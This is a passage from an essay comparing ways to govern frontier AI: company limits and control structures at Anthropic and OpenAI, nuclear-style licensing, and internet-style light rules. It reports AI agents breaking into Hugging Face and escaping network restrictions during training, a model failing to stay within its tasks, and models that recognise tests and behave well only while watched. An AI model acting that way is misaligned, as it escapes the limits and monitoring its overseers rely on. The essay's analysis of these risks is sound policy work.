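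This limit should lapse once the models are good enough, and Amodei says he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. People who oppose autonomous weapons on principle will find his position weak. His opponents in the Pentagon can reasonably object that Anthropic's terms let Anthropic decide when a model is reliable enough.

### Contract, knowledge and a check on the state

The simplest defence of these limits is freedom of contract, the principle behind Wiblin's pacifist printer. Pfizer relied on this principle in 2016 when it tightened distribution to keep its drugs out of lethal injections, although executions were legal in many American states. Those states could still carry out executions, and Alabama later used nitrogen gas. Amodei likewise grants that the Pentagon may choose another contractor, and he offered to help with the transition.

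Developers also know things about their models that customers don't, because they have seen them fail in training and in tests. That alone justifies a warning more easily than a refusal, since a buyer who knows about a defect can choose to accept it. But a general who accepts the risk of a faulty weapon also accepts it for civilians, who haven't agreed to it. The developer's knowledge is therefore a fairly good argument for limits on autonomous weapons. It is a much weaker argument for the surveillance limit, because Anthropic's engineers know how well Claude can assemble a profile but have no special insight into whether the state should have one.

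A better argument for the surveillance limit is that a free society needs people outside the state who can refuse to help the state. If AI replaces the officials whose cooperation a government now needs, the company supplying the AI may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. Supporters of developer limits can accept this argument without believing that executives are wise, as long as they believe it is safer to have several parties able to refuse than none.

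A company's staff can be part of this check. Fortune reports that more than 100 Google workers wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models.

### Who decides inside Anthropic

Whether a developer's refusal protects the public depends partly on who can make it and who can reverse it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two centres of power.

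The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but generally gives it no other vote. The seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder still at the company gets one vote on how to use that share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

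NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to appoint directors willing to do it. The Trust also cannot order anyone to stop training a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

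It is unclear whom the trustees answer to. They elect their own successors, and the agreement that governs them is not public. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumes that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust, but outsiders cannot check who could abolish the body meant to keep the company honest.

The Trust's publicly known decisions are appointments. In early October 2026 it was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats but had filled only three, according to loops. Its appointees therefore made up half of the six-member board, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. Two of the Trust's appointees, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, form the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

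### Who decides inside OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes Sam Altman saying in 2017 that its founders never wanted to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders. The letter argues that OpenAI's charter puts the charitable purpose of benefiting humanity ahead of even the wish to build artificial general intelligence.

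In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model. This is a more direct power than Anthropic's Trust has. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, also oversee the Foundation, and they obtained commitments from OpenAI before they let the change go ahead. But nearly the same people sat on both boards after the restructuring, so the Foundation was hardly an independent overseer.

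Little is known about how the committee has used its power. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever done so.

### The pauses and the dropped pledge

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it suspended reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. In September an agent got past network restrictions during a training run and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in other training and testing in which its most capable models could use outside tools. Later that month the Wall Street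 Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks.

These decisions lost OpenAI time against its competitors, so dismissing them as publicity would be too cynical. But the two pauses came only after agents had escaped, so they are little evidence of whether the company would stop before an accident. The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on a fault it had found in its own tests.

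For years, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. On 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei's statement to the Pentagon, it removed that promise in a new version of its safety policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That same week, it kept two other limits despite the American government's opposition. One possible explanation for the difference is that keeping those two limits risked losing a customer, whereas a long pause might have pushed Anthropic out of the leading group of developers.

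Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would do so briefly, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and longer if the safety work disappointed him. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects and that the company had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

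Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports two facts that make it look smaller. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that worked for 46 weeks and paused for six would still do as much as it would have done in 92 weeks at the previous year's pace. Anthropic's shares also rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

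### Tying capability to monitoring

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a system that shares their aims if it went far beyond their understanding.

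Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested how to measure capability. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the right token.

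Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at recognising tests. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He proposes that they agree on a score and stay below it until they reach a specific milestone, such as finding a replacement for that method.

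This scheme is attractive because a developer could increase capability only by improving its monitoring. But perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure, and Pachocki admits several. Written-out reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity, so a company could respect the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Developers also test on different texts. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among others, which seems about right.

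Both OpenAI texts describe restraint as a disadvantage for a company acting alone. Pachocki says that even publishing the scores helps competitors. Altman and Brockman cite the September pause, which OpenAI began without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Two companies might each be willing to wait three months if the other did, yet both carry on because neither trusts the other. A common rule would let both wait if someone enforced it. InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. Amodei goes further and asks for a law that would let regulators block training or release.

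### Unelected executives

By asking for common rules, the developers largely concede that competition weakens promises. They are less willing to accept the objection that nobody elected them. Luckey pressed this objection, and the Pentagon made it more harshly when it accused Amodei of having a "God complex". Amodei replies that his limits fill a gap until Congress acts. In a CBS interview, he argued that Congress should set formal guardrails (The Singju Post, 2026). *Dario's Treebeard Problem* (Ojha) lists measures Amodei has since proposed, including stronger privacy protection, restrictions on data brokers and limits on domestic autonomous weapons.

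This is a good reply while Congress has not addressed the issue. It would fail if Congress debated mass surveillance and voted for it, because Amodei could no longer say that the law had not caught up. He would have to claim a right to refuse to comply with even a clear democratic decision. Conscientious objectors claim the same right, and many democracies respect it, but they do not usually let objectors decide whether anyone else may fight. Amodei's position is therefore easier to defend when the government can buy a comparable model elsewhere.

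The developers' replies are weakest against the complaint that a few people are deciding for everyone. Altman shares the worry and wants society to steer the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals. Yet OpenAI's executives decide when to train the next model, and at Anthropic even the investors who paid $81 billion for shares in November cannot outvote seven founders. Anthropic's refusal to supply a weapon leaves the public no worse off than if the company had never existed. But the public bears part of the risk when either company trains a model that it may be unable to control, and neither the Trust nor the Foundation gives them a vote.

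## The case for licensing AI as nuclear power is licensed

People who live near a nuclear power station rely on a regulator, since they have no vote on its owner's board. The regulator can refuse the owner permission to build, and it can inspect the plant and shut it down. Supporters of licensing want a similar authority for AI. Developers would keep their models and profits but would need the authority's permission before training or releasing the most dangerous models.

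Licensing is attractive because it requires very little trust in anyone. A regulator can deny licenses to reckless executives, so the public does not have to rely on executives being wise. The regulator also gains no right to use the models itself.

### Private reactors and public permission

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress ended the government monopoly it had created eight years earlier. Companies could build, own and run reactors under Atomic Energy Commission licences lasting up to forty years. The Commission had to refuse any licence it thought would endanger national security or public health, and it could revoke a licence later. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could also take over a private plant and run it, paying compensation.

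Permission alone did not attract investors. In March 1957 a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the Commission estimated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made operators of large reactors buy all the insurance they could get. The Act added a government indemnity of $500 million and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8 per cent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. In 1975 Congress began to replace the indemnity with a shared pool. Now, if an accident exhausts a plant's own insurance, every other operator has to contribute, and about $16 billion is available in total.

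A liability cap weakens an owner's incentive to prevent the largest accidents, and Amodei proposes no such cap for AI. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants a developer that obeyed every safety rule to remain liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) also rejects any presumption that a developer that complied with the rules was careful. This approach deters carelessness better than Price-Anderson does, but it may be worse for victims. Since 1966, nuclear operators have had to give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims need not prove negligence. Someone harmed by an AI model might have to show which precaution the developer should have taken, even though the developer cannot explain what the model did.

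The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics doubted that it could do both honestly. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Not every AI proposal separates these roles. Neely (2026) notes in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the company's bill would have the Commerce Department, whose main business is promoting American industry, ask a judge to stop a release.

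Formal separation does not guarantee independence either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members serve staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to an AI regulator that the White House would control.

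### How a reactor gets and keeps its licence

A company that wants to build a reactor must first write a safety analysis. The company describes the site and the design, and for each of a set of accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, it calculates whether the fuel would overheat and how much radiation would reach the public. The Commission's staff check the work, a separate committee of experts reviews it, and a licensing board holds a hearing before the company may build the reactor. Under the traditional procedure, the company needs a second licence, with a final analysis, to run the plant. Since 1989 it has been able to apply for both permissions at once, but before loading fuel it must still show that the finished plant passes the tests set out in its licence.

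A nuclear plant's designers have to assume that things will break. Ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material, sealed metal tubes hold the pellets, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a concrete building surrounds the vessel. Emergency pumps have backups with separate power supplies. The plant also has an evacuation plan in case all of that fails.

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often all the barriers would fail together. Suppose a cooling pipe leaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, a leak with neither pump working will occur once in 10 million years (1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100). A full assessment adds up thousands of such sequences.

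The two pumps may not fail independently. In 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a bundle of cables, and the fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. If a shared cause like that disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the accident in the example becomes about ten times more likely.

Since the late 1970s, the Commission has stationed inspectors at power stations, where they can go almost anywhere unannounced. Each licence also sets operating limits, and an operator who cannot get back within them must shut down the reactor within hours. In March 1987, the Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

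The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has not always been so firm. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but then let the owner run it until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

Most of these steps have a counterpart in the AI proposals. Amodei wants the risks of a new frontier model assessed when training begins, when the developer's own staff start using it, and again before release. A model's layers of protection might be training to refuse dangerous requests, a separate program that screens conversations, account monitoring, and limits on who can use the strongest version. Instead of resident inspectors, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly as much access as employees.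 Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports that the evaluators could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses, and that he takes bank supervision as a precedent.

The shutdown order is the step AI developers like least. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* describes an October letter in which Anthropic opposed any duty to build switches that shut down a whole model. It would rather disable a single agent or cut off one customer. That may be enough when a customer misuses a sound model, but not when the fault is in the weights, which every copy shares.

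### How safe is safe enough

In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set numerical safety goals for nuclear plants. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

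When the Commission set these goals, accidents killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans each year. The goal for a nearby resident is one-thousandth of that risk, or 1 in 2 million. Nobody can observe a risk that small, so engineers also use a target for the plant itself of no more than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. If one damaged core in ten leads to a large early release of radiation, and such a release gives a nearby resident a 1-in-20 chance of prompt death, the resident's yearly risk is 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20, or 1 in 2 million, which just meets the goal.

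The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores. That is roughly one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the target rate, though the American Commission regulated only one of the five reactors.

Nobody can do this calculation for an AI model, because the failure rates are unknown and there are only opinions to go on. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Spread evenly, that is about 1 per cent a year, or 20,000 times the risk the Commission accepts for someone living beside a reactor. A regulator could hardly refuse a licence because of this estimate, which is a guess about the whole industry and not a measurement of one product. But if people inside the industry hold such views, it seems reasonable to make developers prove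 that a model is safe enough, rather than make the public prove that it isn't.

### Why operators obeyed their own inspectors

In 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered little damage. Nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced the same fault and made the same mistake.

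After the accident, the Commission required better control rooms, more training on simulators and emergency plans for the surrounding area. The companies went further and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which circulates reports of faults and sends teams to observe each plant. The teams, which include engineers on loan from other operators, grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

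The institute cannot legally close a plant, but operators obeyed it mainly because they depended on one another, as the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests. They believed that another meltdown anywhere might finish the whole industry, and the Price-Anderson pool meant that they would share the cost. The industry's mutual insurer required membership and considered the institute's grades when it set premiums. The institute also revealed the grades to the assembled chief executives, which embarrassed anyone who ran a bad plant in front of peers whose opinion he cared about. The Commission's legal power backed the institute as well. While Peach Bottom was closed, the institute told the owner's directors that their management was at fault, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

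American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent two decades later. The institute was not the only cause of this improvement, but its advice was easier to accept because a plant that rarely breaks down is both safer and more profitable.

Live Science suggests that AI developers, who are also hostages of one another, could regulate themselves in the same way. Some are trying to. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for a testing body, which TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes at length. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports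 that the body is called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the labs turned to it after first seeking federal oversight.

Hassabis's plan is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would pay for the new authority, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The rule would cover foreign and open models, but not start-ups or academic systems.

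The nuclear precedent gives least support to the voluntary stage. Electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so their engineers could tell each other about embarrassing faults without losing customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and each would learn a great deal by inspecting the others. The nuclear institute also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, and a stockbroker who defies the financial authority can lose the right to trade. Until the AI tests become compulsory, a developer could ignore the new authority's verdict and release its model. The compulsory stage would be a real licence, and on this point Hassabis's plan is stricter than Anthropic's.

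### When Anthropic would let a regulator block a model

In his June essay, Amodei uses the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as his precedent. He compares current AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, but writes that more powerful ones may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules.

Anthropic's framework, which came out with the essay, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. They would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results and engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their risk report. An agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

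1. The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model as deployed, even with its safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic offers all this as options and suggests several restraints on the agency. One would require it to go to court for any remedy, with temporary orders available if a catastrophe were imminent. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

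That last restraint would protect developers from a vindictive official, which Anthropic has reason to want, but it would also stop the agency from acting if its own scientists found a danger that the developer and a well-qualified evaluator had both missed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff, by contrast, may reject an applicant's calculations because their own differ. More fundamentally, Anthropic is not, strictly speaking, proposing a licence, because a model would be legal under this framework until the agency won its case, whereas a reactor is illegal until the Commission permits it.

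The draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October seems narrower still. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the government could block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Neely is right to worry about the definitions, including that of "imminent". A reactor with a 1-in-1,000 chance of core damage each year would miss the Commission's target by a factor of ten, yet few judges would call the accident imminent. Anthropic uses different thresholds elsewhere, a "significant" risk in its June framework and a "serious" one in its October letter to California's governor.

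By the end of November, Amodei wanted the authorities to be able to block a developer from training a model or using it internally, whereas his earlier proposal only let them block its release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait. This is closer to how reactors are licensed, because the regulator could step in before a dangerous model exists.

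He also wants states to be free to add stricter rules, with federal law as "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Nuclear law instead reserves the regulation of radiation safety at power stations for the federal Commission.

OpenAI's proposal from the spring is weaker. A reviewer in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposed evaluator could not block a deployment and that most of the institutions the proposal depends on do not exist yet.

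### Reactors fail in ways that engineers understand

The comparison is weakest at the first step of licensing, the safety analysis. Engineers did not foresee everything about reactors, as Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island showed, but they know the physics that any accident must obey. They can calculate the most heat that a given amount of fuel will produce after shutdown, and a regulator can require them to design cooling for more than that.

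*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests show only the minimum an AI model can do, and that people may get much more out of it in the real world than the evaluators did. Safeguards therefore have to cover more than the tests revealed, but nobody knows how much more.

A model's safeguards may also fail together. Suppose a refusal, a filter and a monitor each miss one dangerous request in 100. If they miss independently, one dangerous request in a million gets past all three. But if the filter and the monitor are also models with similar training, a trick that fools one may well fool the others, and the real figure could be closer to one in 100. A model that recognises when people are testing it would be worse, because it could mislead them in every test by behaving well only while being tested.

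The Commission's safety goals exclude sabotage because nobody can sensibly estimate how often it will happen. Instead, the Commission describes the attackers a plant must be able to repel and stages mock assaults to test the guards. AI regulators could do the same for hackers and would-be poisoners, and developers already hire people to attack their models. This approach seems a better guide to misuse than probabilistic risk assessment.

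A defender of licensing can reply that regulators approve many things without understanding them. Doctors prescribed some useful drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, and drug regulators rely mainly on trials. This reply is partly right, because licensing requires tests that predict what will happen outside the laboratory, whether or not anyone can explain why. But unlike drugs, some models may behave well because they are being tested, so their test results might not predict how they behave in use.

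Amodei would block models above certain levels of capability but concedes that the measures are still in development. The rule therefore cannot yet work, according to Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company and is quoted in Business Standard. A regulator could still require what it can check, such as secure storage of the weights and honest reports of incidents. It could also allow a model for a few customers first and widen the licence as evidence comes in, much as a new reactor starts at low power.

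Some politicians don't want to wait for better tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A strict licensing authority would have to refuse to license such a system anyway, but the developer could reapply with new evidence. Under a ban, Congress would have to change the law first.

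### What regulation cost the nuclear industry

American reactors became much more expensive to build. Congressional Budget Office figures published in 2008 show that reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $1,300 per kilowatt of capacity, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, while those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $4,800. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for decades. Many burned coal instead, and its smoke caused deaths every year that were not covered by reactor safety goals.

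Regulation explains a substantial part of the rise in reactor costs, but probably not most of it. New rules after Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island forced companies to tear out and rebuild parts of half-finished plants while interest on their loans mounted. But costs were rising steeply well before 1979, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, writing in *Joule* in 2020, attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of labour, though some of that supervision existed to satisfy regulation. South Korea also licenses its reactors, and it kept costs under control by building a few designs repeatedly. Even with the combined licence, the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

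Amodei sees this kind of harm in medicine, and complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators. He also accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. But he argues that the dangers of AI are now clear enough to justify targeted rules. The reviews being discussed are also short by nuclear standards. A thirty-day review before release would be a nuisance to a company that earns billions, but it would not make the company abandon the product.

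We should be cautious about that reassurance, because regulators also reviewed the first reactors fairly quickly. They added rules later, usually after an accident, and each one looked sensible by itself. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to add rules, since the public blames officials for the disasters they permit but seldom for the medicines or cheap electricity that never arrive. A numerical goal helps a little, because it gives a regulator some grounds for saying a product is already safe enough.

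### Does a licence protect the companies that already have one?

NuScale, an American company with a new design for a small reactor, said it spent over $500 million preparing its application. The Commission took about six years to certify the design. An established manufacturer can absorb such costs, but a newcomer has to raise the money before it has anything to sell. Desai suspects that the leading AI companies want similar hurdles for newcomers. He says they face cheaper Chinese models and can protect themselves with "barriers which they will define". Neely makes the milder point that regulated companies tend to propose a standard they can already meet.

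Both are right to be suspicious, but a rule can be justified even if a company gains from it. Airlines with good mechanics benefit from maintenance rules that passengers also want. The suspicion is more relevant to who should write the standard than to whether there should be one. In its framework, Anthropic suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random, so that developers can't choose lenient ones, but it does not say who would keep the largest developers from dominating the agency.

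The more direct reply is that the proposed rules exempt small companies. Hassabis would leave out start-ups, and companies below Anthropic's proposed financial thresholds would not need an evaluator. This protects newcomers as long as a dangerous model is very expensive to train. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold might then make more sense. If small companies could train dangerous models, a regulator would have to either require expensive reviews from them or let them release those models without any.

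## The case for light rules and shared control, as with the internet

People who oppose licensing AI want developers to have the freedom that people starting websites had in the 1990s, when nobody needed a regulator's permission. Google began as two graduate students' research project and could not have paid for six years of review before its first search. Opponents of licensing would punish harmful uses of AI and leave other decisions to multistakeholder governance, the kind of shared control under which the internet developed.

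### How Washington let go of the internet

The Pentagon's ARPANET connected its first computers in 1969. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that pays for research, built a faster network called NSFNET for universities and barred most commercial traffic from it. Companies built their own networks. Congress loosened the Foundation's rules in 1992, and in April 1995 the Foundation shut down the NSFNET backbone because commercial carriers could replace it. The government stopped paying for one network and left the others to connect to each other, rather than selling the internet.

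Congress also had to decide who was responsible for what users posted online. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message because the company screened posts and so acted like a publisher. The ruling gave services an incentive not to screen posts, which Section 230 removed in 1996. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher of what its users write, and the service may remove material in good faith without losing that protection. The protection does not cover federal crimes, copyright infringement or anything the service itself helped to create. The last exception matters for AI because a chatbot composes its own answers. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the section, have said that it does not protect generative AI.

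In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. The administration wanted governments to avoid undue restrictions and to keep any necessary laws simple, predictable and minimal. It still wanted courts to enforce contracts and officials to pursue fraud.

### What the United States could veto

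The government kept one unusual power, control over the root zone, which is the master list that tells computers where to find the directory for each top-level domain, such as .com or .fr. Jon Postel, an engineer, had long managed the assignment of names and numbers under a government contract. In January 1998 he asked the operators of eight of the servers that publish the list to copy it from his machine instead of the official one, and they did. The White House told him to undo the change, and he did so within about a week.

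Later that year Postel and others founded the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit that coordinates names and addresses. Until 2016, ICANN checked each request to change the root, the Commerce Department authorised it, and a company called Verisign edited the list. The department could therefore veto the creation, removal or redirection of any top-level domain. It could also give ICANN's job to someone else when the contract ran out. It had no such power over individual websites, new software, or a network's decision to connect.

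The department's influence extended beyond its formal veto. In 2005 it asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, after thousands of people complained. ICANN did not approve the domain until 2011.

On 1 October 2016 the contract expired and the second step disappeared. No government can now veto a change that ICANN has approved. Governments advise ICANN through a committee, but 60 per cent of the board can vote to reject even their unanimous advice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to have Russia's domains revoked, and ICANN refused. ICANN is a Californian corporation, so it still has to obey American courts. But nobody has override authority over the internet as a whole, and nobody had it before 2016 either.

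An equivalent of ICANN for AI would probably have little to manage. Network operators accept ICANN's list because an operator who used a different one would lose access to part of the internet. AI models do not depend on each other in this way. Engineers and companies could agree on excellent safety standards, but a developer who ignored them would still have a working model.

### AI as a normal technology

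*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed case for light rules. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic measures, and that its effects will arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

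They expect slow effects because a new AI method does nothing until somebody turns it into a product and organisations learn to use it. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines. Similarly, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old, but they still illustrate the difference between trying a tool and depending on it. If dependence comes slowly, regulators have time to watch each use and write rules for it.

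Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models and bans on open models. They argue that enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive, because the techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. Restrictions would also leave everyone relying on a few models with the same flaws. Computer worms were able to spread in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

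They also argue, on moral grounds, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that AI may escape control. This is a serious argument, but it also applies to a developer's belief that its model is safe, which people who never agreed to bear the risks may reasonably reject.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) describes three features that make an intervention extraordinary. It acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the more justification it needs. A licensing statute would have the first two, but unlike an emergency order, it would go through Congress.

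These arguments do not oppose all regulation. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, notes that the 2025 argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. The two authors also credit the ESIGN Act of 2000, which made electronic signatures legally valid, with helping people trust online commerce.

### Industrialisation and open models

Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar policy by comparing AI to industrialisation, which free societies handled by regulating particular weapons and uses. He distrusts broader rules because the vocabulary of AI risk is so vague. On Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines officials calling a model "manipulative" because it criticises the president's tariffs, or treating a model's refusal to help with surveillance as a dangerous kind of autonomy. He admits he does not know how to design a regulator that governments would not be tempted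 to abuse. He thinks he differs from supporters of state control mainly in expecting many companies to compete at every level of the industry.

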